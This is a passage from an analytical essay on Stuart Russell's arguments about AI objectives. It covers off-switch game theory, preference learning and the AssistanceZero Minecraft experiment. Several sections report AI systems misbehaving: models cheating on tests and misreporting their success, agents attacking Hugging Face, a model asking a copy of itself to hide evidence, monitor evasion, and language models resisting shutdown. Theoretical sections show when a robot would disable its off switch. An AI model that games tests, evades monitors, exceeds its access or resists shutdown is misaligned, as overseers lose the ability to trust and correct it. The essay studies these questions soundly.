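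Cheating can still be common on particular tasks when the average rate is low. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's finding that the later Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. It also cites a review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming test, conducted by Cursor, which makes programming tools. In that review, another model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer.

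Rogero says the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more, even though he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On a test called ImpossibleBench, more capable models also cheated more, except for Claude models, but on one called SpecBench they cheated less. He is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated. Results from another benchmark suggest that these findings differ because models that behave well on ordinary tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. A more capable model finds more tasks easy and has less need to cheat on them, but people also give it harder tasks.

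Training a model on a score may also make it prioritise the score more. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, tested what o3 does when people's instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. o3 favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more as training went on. This is one model under artificial conditions, but the change was in the direction Russell fears.

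### Failures outside the laboratory

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. Small-scale trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

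This is close to a standard example of a bad proxy. People liked the model's individual answers and it did well on the company's measurements, but it was worse for them overall. It is weaker evidence about the effect of capability, because the main change was to the reward. It also gives some support to the approach of correcting faults as they appear, because users noticed this one within days.

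Many faults of this kind do no damage. Rogero recounts how OpenAI rewarded a "nerdy" personality and found that the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins. Later models learned from those answers and mentioned goblins even more. But he also cites a study by the research group Transluce of real conversations with programming agents. In nearly 2% of the conversations, an agent seriously misled the user about its success or weakened the checks on its work.

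The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Rogero writes that they were apparently trying to cheat on their tests, while METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

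On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to another goal, much as the coffee robot disables its off switch, and not in order to harm it. This is also the clearest case in which capability made the harm possible, since older models could not have obtained the same information even if they had tried. However, the agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so they may have been more willing to attack than in ordinary work.

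OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release because of such faults. But the model's behaviour is poor evidence about wrong objectives, because it could come from a badly chosen reward or from a goal the model learned by accident.

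### Do feeds change people to make them predictable?

Russell's main everyday example, which predates all of these models, is social media. He argues that algorithms that maximise clicks will learn to change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that this may contribute to polarisation. This claim goes further than saying that feeds amplify divisive content and that users dislike it, since both could be true without anybody's preferences changing.

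There is good evidence that at least one feed amplified divisive content. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed 806 users in early 2023 with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%.

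Results from Facebook and Instagram are more mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Compared with people who kept the usual algorithm, these users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

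Whether users seem to want what the algorithm chooses depends on the measure. People in the Twitter study rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological one, but they did not prefer its political posts, which made them feel worse about the other side. Users with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram spent much less time there, which the companies could take as a sign that people prefer the algorithm. Russell would answer that time is only a proxy for what people want, since someone can spend an hour arguing with strangers and regret it.

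The evidence that feeds change people is newer and more mixed. Guess and colleagues found that three months of chronological feeds had no significant effect on polarisation, although critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of that period, so the algorithmic feed used for comparison was not quite the usual one. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied YouTube-style recommendations for nearly 9,000 people and also found little effect on their opinions.

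Two other experiments did find changes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in users' feeds on X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, users' feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, and were warmer in the group that saw less hostility. This shows that such posts affect how people feel about the other party, but the researchers chose the ranking, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm.

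In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Those who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not move back, apparently because they still followed the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to. If this is right, correcting an objective does not always reverse its effects on people.

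None of these experiments tested whether people had become more predictable, or whether the algorithm gained anything by changing them. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, a short-sighted algorithm has no incentive to plan such a change, even if it causes one. The best support so far for Russell's full claim comes from simulations, including one he co-wrote in 2022. In these simulations, systems that plan for long-term engagement have an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. The experiments support the more modest claim that a feed built to maximise engagement can show people political content they don't want and sometimes change their opinions.

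### Losing control

People could still stop nearly all of this once they noticed it. Marklund and colleagues describe most known reward hacking as benign, and METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)". Loss of control would be a different kind of problem, because people could no longer change the objective or switch the machine off.

According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for over two months before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the faults they had used and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI then moved to contain them, so people kept control in the end, but the usual method of finding and fixing faults had already failed once.

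METR has also examined the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and sustaining such a deployment against determined opposition would be much harder than starting one. But METR was judging existing systems, whereas Russell's original argument was about future ones.

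It will also get harder to tell whether the problem is improving. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or to avoid the monitor. METR cites experiments in which strong pressure of this kind led to evasion. A future model that appears to cheat less in tests could therefore be safer or just better at hiding its cheating. METR thinks outside evaluators cannot tell which is true from the usual pre-release tests, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

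## Whether uncertainty makes a machine accept being switched off

If tests can't reliably tell a safe machine from one that hides its faults, people need to be able to switch it off when something goes wrong. The coffee robot would disable its switch. Russell and his colleagues think a robot in an assistance game would leave the switch working, because a person who reaches for it shows the robot something about what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a very small game. Most of the debate since has been about what happens when one of the proof's assumptions fails.

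### The off-switch theorem

Suppose a robot gardener is considering whether to fell an old tree. Felling it is worth $U$ to the owner, who knows $U$, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options. It can disable its off switch and fell the tree at once, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the owner its plan and wait. A rational owner lets it go ahead if $U$ is positive and switches it off if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so the same is true on average:

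$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the tree is diseased and felling it gains 10 points. There is a 0.2 probability that it is healthy and was planted by the owner's grandfather, in which case felling it loses 20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner stops the robot if the tree is healthy. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone.

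The advantage of waiting is the smaller of the robot's expected gain in the good cases (8 here) and its expected loss in the bad ones (4). Both are above zero if the robot gives any probability to each kind of case, so even a robot that is 99.9% sure about the tree does slightly better by waiting for a rational owner.

The result depends on the owner's reasons for pressing the switch. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disconnect the switch. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to solve the problem by adjusting a fixed utility function, without treating the press as information. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

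### When the owner makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whichever case she is in. Waiting is then worth

$$8(1-e) - 4e = 8 - 12e$$

which is more than 4 only if $e$ is below one third. If she is wrong more often than that, a robot that cares only about her interests will disable the switch. In general, for an action that gains $g$ with probability $p$ and otherwise loses $l$, and that is worth taking on average, the robot waits only if

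$$e < \frac{(1-p)\,l}{p\,g + (1-p)\,l}$$

| Robot's probability that felling gains 10 | Worth of acting at once | Worth of waiting for an owner who never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore a person. They write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

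The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) derive a formula with separate rates for blocking good actions and allowing bad ones. If the owner blocks a good felling with probability $e_1$ and allows a bad one with probability $e_2$, waiting is worth $8(1-e_1) - 4e_2$. A careless owner who approves everything leaves the robot with 4 points, the same as it would get by acting alone. A nervous owner who stops every bad felling but also blocks 60% of the good ones leaves it with 3.2. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass the nervous owner but not the careless one, which is awkward because most people would want a cautious person in charge of the switch.

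Wängberg and colleagues model human error as a chance that the human tries to minimise her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive and model mistakes as noise, so that people mostly choose wrongly when the options are close in value. The human first reveals her tastes through comparisons, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter, and the robot works out which utility functions could explain her choices. They again find that the robot will defer to a human who sometimes errs only if it is uncertain about her utility. For a robot that treats a single estimate of her utility as certain, deferring is never the best choice.

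### Why deference fades

Raising the robot's confidence from 0.8 to 0.98 cuts the rate of human error it tolerates from a third to about 4%, and few people are right 96% of the time about anything difficult. A machine that learns from people should become more confident over the years, so the theorem gives less protection as the machine learns more, or as it comes to believe that it has.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. The robot in the off-switch game waits for its owner's reaction because that reaction carries information about its objective, not because it respects her authority. Once it has learned everything it can from her reactions, a further objection gives it no reason to stop.

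The robot may bypass its owner even while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the off switch is the only source of information about the objective, and that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Suppose the robot could settle the question of the grandfather by reading the family's papers, which would reduce its payoff by 0.6 points. Disabling the switch and reading the papers is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, while waiting for an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 6.8, so the robot disables the switch.

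Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation and found that the extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robot less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so this remedy may reduce usefulness most in the machines where it is most needed.

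### Whether it ought to fade

Perhaps a machine that knows better should stop deferring. Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, argued in 2017 that when people are imperfect, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can do more for them than one that follows every order. If the robot is 98% confident that an action is good and its owner errs 10% of the time, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 8.78, so an obedient robot would leave its owner about 0.6 points worse off each time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about the uncertainty approach in which Milli and colleagues saw this disobedience as a benefit and Ryan Carey saw it as a flaw.

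The case for disobedience is sound if the robot's 98% confidence is accurate. But if only half of the trees it feels this sure about should come down, it still expects 9.4 from acting, when acting would average 5 − 10 = −5 and waiting for the same owner would average 3.5. The robot cannot find the mistake by repeating the calculation, because it would use its own probabilities again. People want an off switch mainly for situations like this, where the machine misjudges how likely it is to be wrong.

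Unlike ordinary overconfidence, a prior that excludes the truth can't be corrected by more evidence, and here correction can even backfire. Suppose the robot gardener's designers never considered that anyone might be attached to a tree, so every hypothesis it has implies that felling this one is good. When the owner presses the off switch, the robot can learn only about her reliability. If it starts out 90% sure that she is careful and errs 5% of the time, and gives a 10% chance to her being careless and erring half the time, one press raises the probability that she is careless to 53%. Three presses raise it to 99%, so the robot gives her objections less weight the more she objects.

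Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which a programmer's error in the machine's model of rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.) He compares these difficulties with those Soares and colleagues described. He would prefer systems that obey as long as one small, verified module works correctly, even if parts of the prior are wrong. That seems to me the right aim for a safety device, since people need it most when the rest of the machine has failed. However, Carey also found difficulties with simple ways of building one.

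### When the machine and the person know different things

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, with Russell as a co-author, drop this assumption. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine doesn't. The machine knows whether the deletion code it has obtained is the old or the new kind, and she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

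| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the machine always asks first, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that a question means new code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the machine act without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and its only aim is to help her.

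If the machine could tell her which code it has, she could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can report everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But sharing only some of the missing information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always asks if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, then under the best plan the machine runs one kind of code without asking. In other cases, adding one message to those the machine can send changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

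These examples are artificial, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything similar happens in practice. Even a plan that gives the user the highest payoff can be worrying, because the payoff may omit something she cares about, and a machine that asks her less often gives her fewer chances to notice.

Carey and Tom Everitt set out conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. Their proof in *Human Control* (2023) requires, among other things, that the machine know what the human has observed and that she never ask for shutdown when carrying on would be better. The file-deletion game violates the first condition, and the nervous owner violates the second.

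### What the machine's own reasoning has to be like

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the theorem's assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility, is certain to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and correctly infers the human's preferences from her response.

The last assumption can fail because of a bad microphone. In one of Neth's examples, a digital assistant is considering a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the assistant is sure to hear her correctly. If it confuses "yes" and "no" with probability $e$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41e$. It therefore does better to book without asking if it mishears more than about 1.2% of answers. Mishearing a correct answer has the same effect here as an owner's mistake.

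Expected utility may also be the wrong rule for a cautious machine. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent following one can prefer not to learn something that might mislead it. Designers might choose such a rule for safety, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot risk-averse to keep it out of the lava, but they would lose the guarantee that the machine will always choose to hear from people.

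Applying Bayes' rule exactly is too hard for any computer in large problems, and a sensible machine would know that its reasoning might go wrong. Neth argues that any chance of this, however small, creates some situation in which the machine should refuse free information. This refutes the claim that an uncertain machine *always* defers. It matters less when the advantage of waiting is large. The gardener with a confidence of 0.8 gains 4 points by waiting, and a slight chance of faulty reasoning is unlikely to cancel that. It could more easily cancel an advantage of 0.02 points, so Neth's objections matter most for a confident machine.

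### A machine with no stake in how long it runs

Other researchers want a machine to accept shutdown whatever it believes about people. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Such an agent tries to prevent or cause the pressing depending on which outcome it expects to be better, and a useful agent will often have a preference.

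Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that nobody in Thornley's main model asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down likewise gives a machine a reason to think that continuing would be disastrous, and a machine that cares about people's wishes may also dislike defying them. The first point is the reasoning behind the off-switch game, and it works only if the machine believes the disaster is possible. The second requires a machine that has already learned to care about people's wishes.

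Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent has a preference between two futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Let $A$ be a future in which it collects one coin and shuts down early, $A^+$ one in which it collects two coins and shuts down equally early, and $B$ one in which it runs for longer. The agent prefers $A^+$ to $A$, but has no preference between either of them and $B$. Its preferences follow the same pattern as those of the woman choosing between two countries. Thornley hopes that such an agent will make no effort to change its shutdown time, but will work well for as long as it runs.

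Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave like this on small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. The training reward shrank if an agent kept choosing games of the same length. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each possible length, and usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

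Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out the value of a longer game. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. A perfectly neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score. An ordinary agent would always take the long game and collect ten. Cullen and colleagues recognise this loss. It would be worth accepting if machines were otherwise likely to resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that they are.

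The neutral agent also presses the delay button half the time. That is harmless on a grid, but people may not want a machine that delays its own shutdown at random. The agent's behaviour when the button takes no effort to press also doesn't settle whether larger systems trained this way would make no effort to delay shutdown.

### Ranking the command above the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also use incomplete preferences, but assign them to the human. Developers who collect ratings usually make people pick one of two answers. A rater who finds neither better may choose at random, and later choose the other way. If this happened with a third of the pairs, a machine that assumed the rater had a complete ranking would estimate that she was wrong about one time in six. That is far above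 the 4% error that the confident gardener tolerates, so forcing people to choose could train a machine to rely less on their judgement. Letting raters say that they can't compare two answers would avoid this.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict ranking. The robot gardener first compares its options by whether they obey a shutdown command, and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of gardening can outweigh an order to stop. A finite penalty for disobeying can always be outweighed by a valuable enough job. If the robot loses 1,000 points for ignoring the command, for example, it will still ignore it when the job is worth 1,001. "Non-Archimedean" in the paper's title refers to a scale of value on which one thing can be infinitely more important than another.

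A strict ranking also causes problems when the robot is unsure what will happen. If the ranking applies to probabilities, lowering the chance of missing a command from two in a billion to one in a billion takes priority over any amount of work, and the robot could spend all day checking its microphone. If it applies only once a command has arrived, the robot may gain by preventing commands from arriving. Aran Nayebi's 2025 design addresses the second problem by making access to the switch a separate goal and ranking both it and deference above the task, but training must also leave any such ranking intact.

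### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known tests of whether language models resist being switched off, and Thorstad reports their results. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which the model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

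When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message made clear that models should comply even if this interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when it said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight.

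The models may have been confused about which instruction to follow, since the researchers had also asked them to finish the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this explanation on three leading models. Resistance disappeared when they explained that the models could comply by continuing to use the command as before. It also disappeared when they said that the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one, which should have increased resistance in a model with a strong drive to survive. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4's rates, and a machine that keeps running after people have told it to stop is still a concern even if it is only confused. But a shutdown in these tests only interrupted some maths, and all three models that resisted date from 2025.

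None of this tests the off-switch theorem, which concerns a machine that is trying to maximise a person's utility and treats her decision as evidence about that utility. Nobody has shown that language models work this way. The warning also gave the models no reason to think that solving more problems would be bad for anyone. The script was closer to an accidental shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, than to an owner who has heard the plan and objects, and the theorem gives a machine no reason to accept an accidental shutdown. Compliance with an instruction wouldn't confirm the theorem either, since a model might comply without being uncertain about what the user wanted.

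A proper test would need a machine that estimates what a person wants and has accurate information about how reliable she is. Researchers could vary her error rate and the machine's confidence separately. If the theorem describes the machine, it should leave the switch alone at a confidence of 0.8 until she is wrong a third of the time. At a confidence of 0.98, it should start to bypass her when she is wrong about 4% of the time.

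## Whether machines can learn what people want well enough to help

Testing the off-switch theorem requires a machine that can estimate what a person wants, as does everything else Russell hopes for from assistance games. Whether engineers can build such a machine depends on how much people's behaviour can reveal about what they want.

### One cup of tea, two explanations

A man who can have tea or coffee takes tea every morning. Two explanations fit equally well:

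| What he wants | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | He picks whatever he likes more | Takes tea |
| Coffee | He picks whatever he likes less | Takes tea |

If a man always chooses tea over coffee, a robot that assumes he acts on his wishes will bring him tea, and one that assumes he always acts against them will bring him coffee. Watching him for another year would not show which assumption is right. Asking him wouldn't either, because his answer is also behaviour, and a man who wanted coffee but always acted against his wishes would ask for tea.

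Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, mistakes included. The pair fits the person's behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any reward function at all, some planner fits, since a planner can ignore $R$ and simply produce $\pi$. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. And if $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

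$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so every sensible explanation has a reversed twin that fits just as well.

Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both what a person wants and how they choose, and find that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't identify the true one. The reversed explanation adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. An even simpler explanation is that the man wants nothing and takes tea regardless. The true account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is a conjecture that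 the true account is longer, but the result about reversed explanations assumes only a reasonable programming language.

A machine therefore needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to their wants, and it can't get that assumption from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants, for example that the man isn't drinking tea to spite himself, so they must share assumptions of this kind, and engineers could build them into machines. The theorem rules out learning what people want with no assumptions, and the practical problem is to find assumptions that are accurate enough.

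### When more evidence makes things worse

Researchers most often assume that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". In this model, the probability that someone takes action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is how good the action is for her and $\beta$ is how reliably she chooses. Her mistakes are random, and she makes more of them when the options are close in value.

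Real mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose a woman wants to get up at six but presses the snooze button every morning. If the better option is worth one point more than the other and $\beta = 1$, the model predicts that she will press snooze 27% of the time if she wants to get up and 73% of the time if she wants to sleep. Each press therefore multiplies the odds that she wants to sleep by about 2.7. If a machine starts with a 99% probability that she wants to get up, after ten mornings it will put the probability that she wants to sleep above 99%.

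The machine has treated one habit as ten independent mistakes. More mornings only make it more confident, which gives it less reason to let her overrule it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one attempt to deal with this, in which a flexible model of human choice starts close to noisy rationality and then adapts to a person's systematic errors.

### What teaching adds

In an assistance game, the machine can do more than watch, because the person can choose actions that inform it. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, proves that a robot which treats people as if they were acting alone can infer only so much, however rational they are, and shows that teaching can remove this limit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, illustrate both results with building blocks.

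A person and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The person places a block first, then the robot places the last one.

Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the wide shape, and she wants that shape. She puts her block at the side. A person working alone would certainly do this for the wide shape, and would do it half the time for the tall one, so the robot's belief in the wide shape becomes

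$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the tall shape, so it puts its block on top. Putting her own block on top would also have spoiled the wide shape, so she has no way to get the shape she wants. The same happens whenever the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the person cannot correct it.

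Now suppose she also considers what the robot will learn from her move. If she wants the tall shape, both moves are equally good for building it, but a block on top makes it clear which shape she wants, so she puts it there. A block at the side then means she wants the wide shape. If the robot expects her to reason this way and initially gave each shape some chance, however small, it can be certain after one move. In the paperclip game, the person sometimes had to give up a little value to teach the machine. Here she gives up none, and the proof that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategies covers only games where teaching requires no such sacrifice.

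The benefit disappears if she isn't teaching. If the 20% figure is accurate, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Robot assumes she acts alone | Robot expects her to teach |
|---|---|---|
| She acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| She teaches | 80% | 100% |

The bad case in the table arises when people who want the tall shape happen to put their block at the side, which the robot takes as a clear request for the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects teaching is still better in one respect, because it responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. This argument is reasonable for blocks, where a person can see at once how the robot has misunderstood her and send a clearer signal next time, but it is less reassuring when she sees the result only after the damage is done.

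Their proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person. With the robot settings from their graphs, someone with $\beta = 1$ who wanted the tall shape would choose the clearer move only 61% of the time. After a block at the side, the robot would give the wide shape a probability of about 31%, and would again build the wrong shape. They tested all this by calculation, without human participants. Teaching doesn't solve the problem of the tea drinker either, because a signal is informative only if the machine assumes that the person wants it to understand her.

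### Building houses in Minecraft

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. It takes place in a simplified Minecraft, the video game, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. A person sees the blueprint of a house, which the assistant cannot see. Both can walk around, place blocks and break them. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each incorrect one.

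Laidlaw and colleagues first used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train an assistant with a simulated human. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it mainly learned that building loses points. The best of many adjusted versions still built only 7% of the house. That version earned points only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded this way might gain by keeping the human from building.

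The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this in a board game because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. The Minecraft assistant is given neither the blueprint nor the person's next action, so a neural network predicts both. For every position in the grid, the network assigns a probability to each of the ten block types, including air. It also assigns probabilities to the person's possible next actions.

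The search then works as follows. It considers a possible move for the assistant, draws a human action from the network's predictions, and works out the resulting position. It scores the step by averaging over the predicted blueprints,

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_\theta R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

where $\theta$ is a possible blueprint, $s$ is the current state of the grid, and $h'$ is the history including the latest actions. It repeats this many times, looking further ahead along the more promising lines. For example, if the network gives 80% to stone at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. At 40% it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait for more evidence. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network towards the true blueprints, the moves the human actually made and the choices the search recommended.

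The assistant developed some useful behaviours that nobody had programmed. It dug out the foundation once the person had marked the outline. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The assistants needed a simulated human to practise with during training, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained only to earn reward. They predicted people's behaviour poorly and built far too fast, finishing the house in about ten minutes, when real people had completed 80% of it. A model that imitated recordings of five people had completed only 41% by then, because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning towards the goal and reached 75%. Assistants trained with the two reward-only models were the least helpful, which suggests that an accurate model of human error matters in practice.

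The experimenters had assigned the houses, so they knew the goal and could tell people's mistakes from their preferences in the recordings. Nobody can do this for the tea drinker by observation alone. Designers could collect similar data for other tasks where they set the goal, but they cannot set what a person wants from life.

With the combined human model, the assistant did much better than two alternatives:

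| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action, like autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then fine-tuned to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they worked alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

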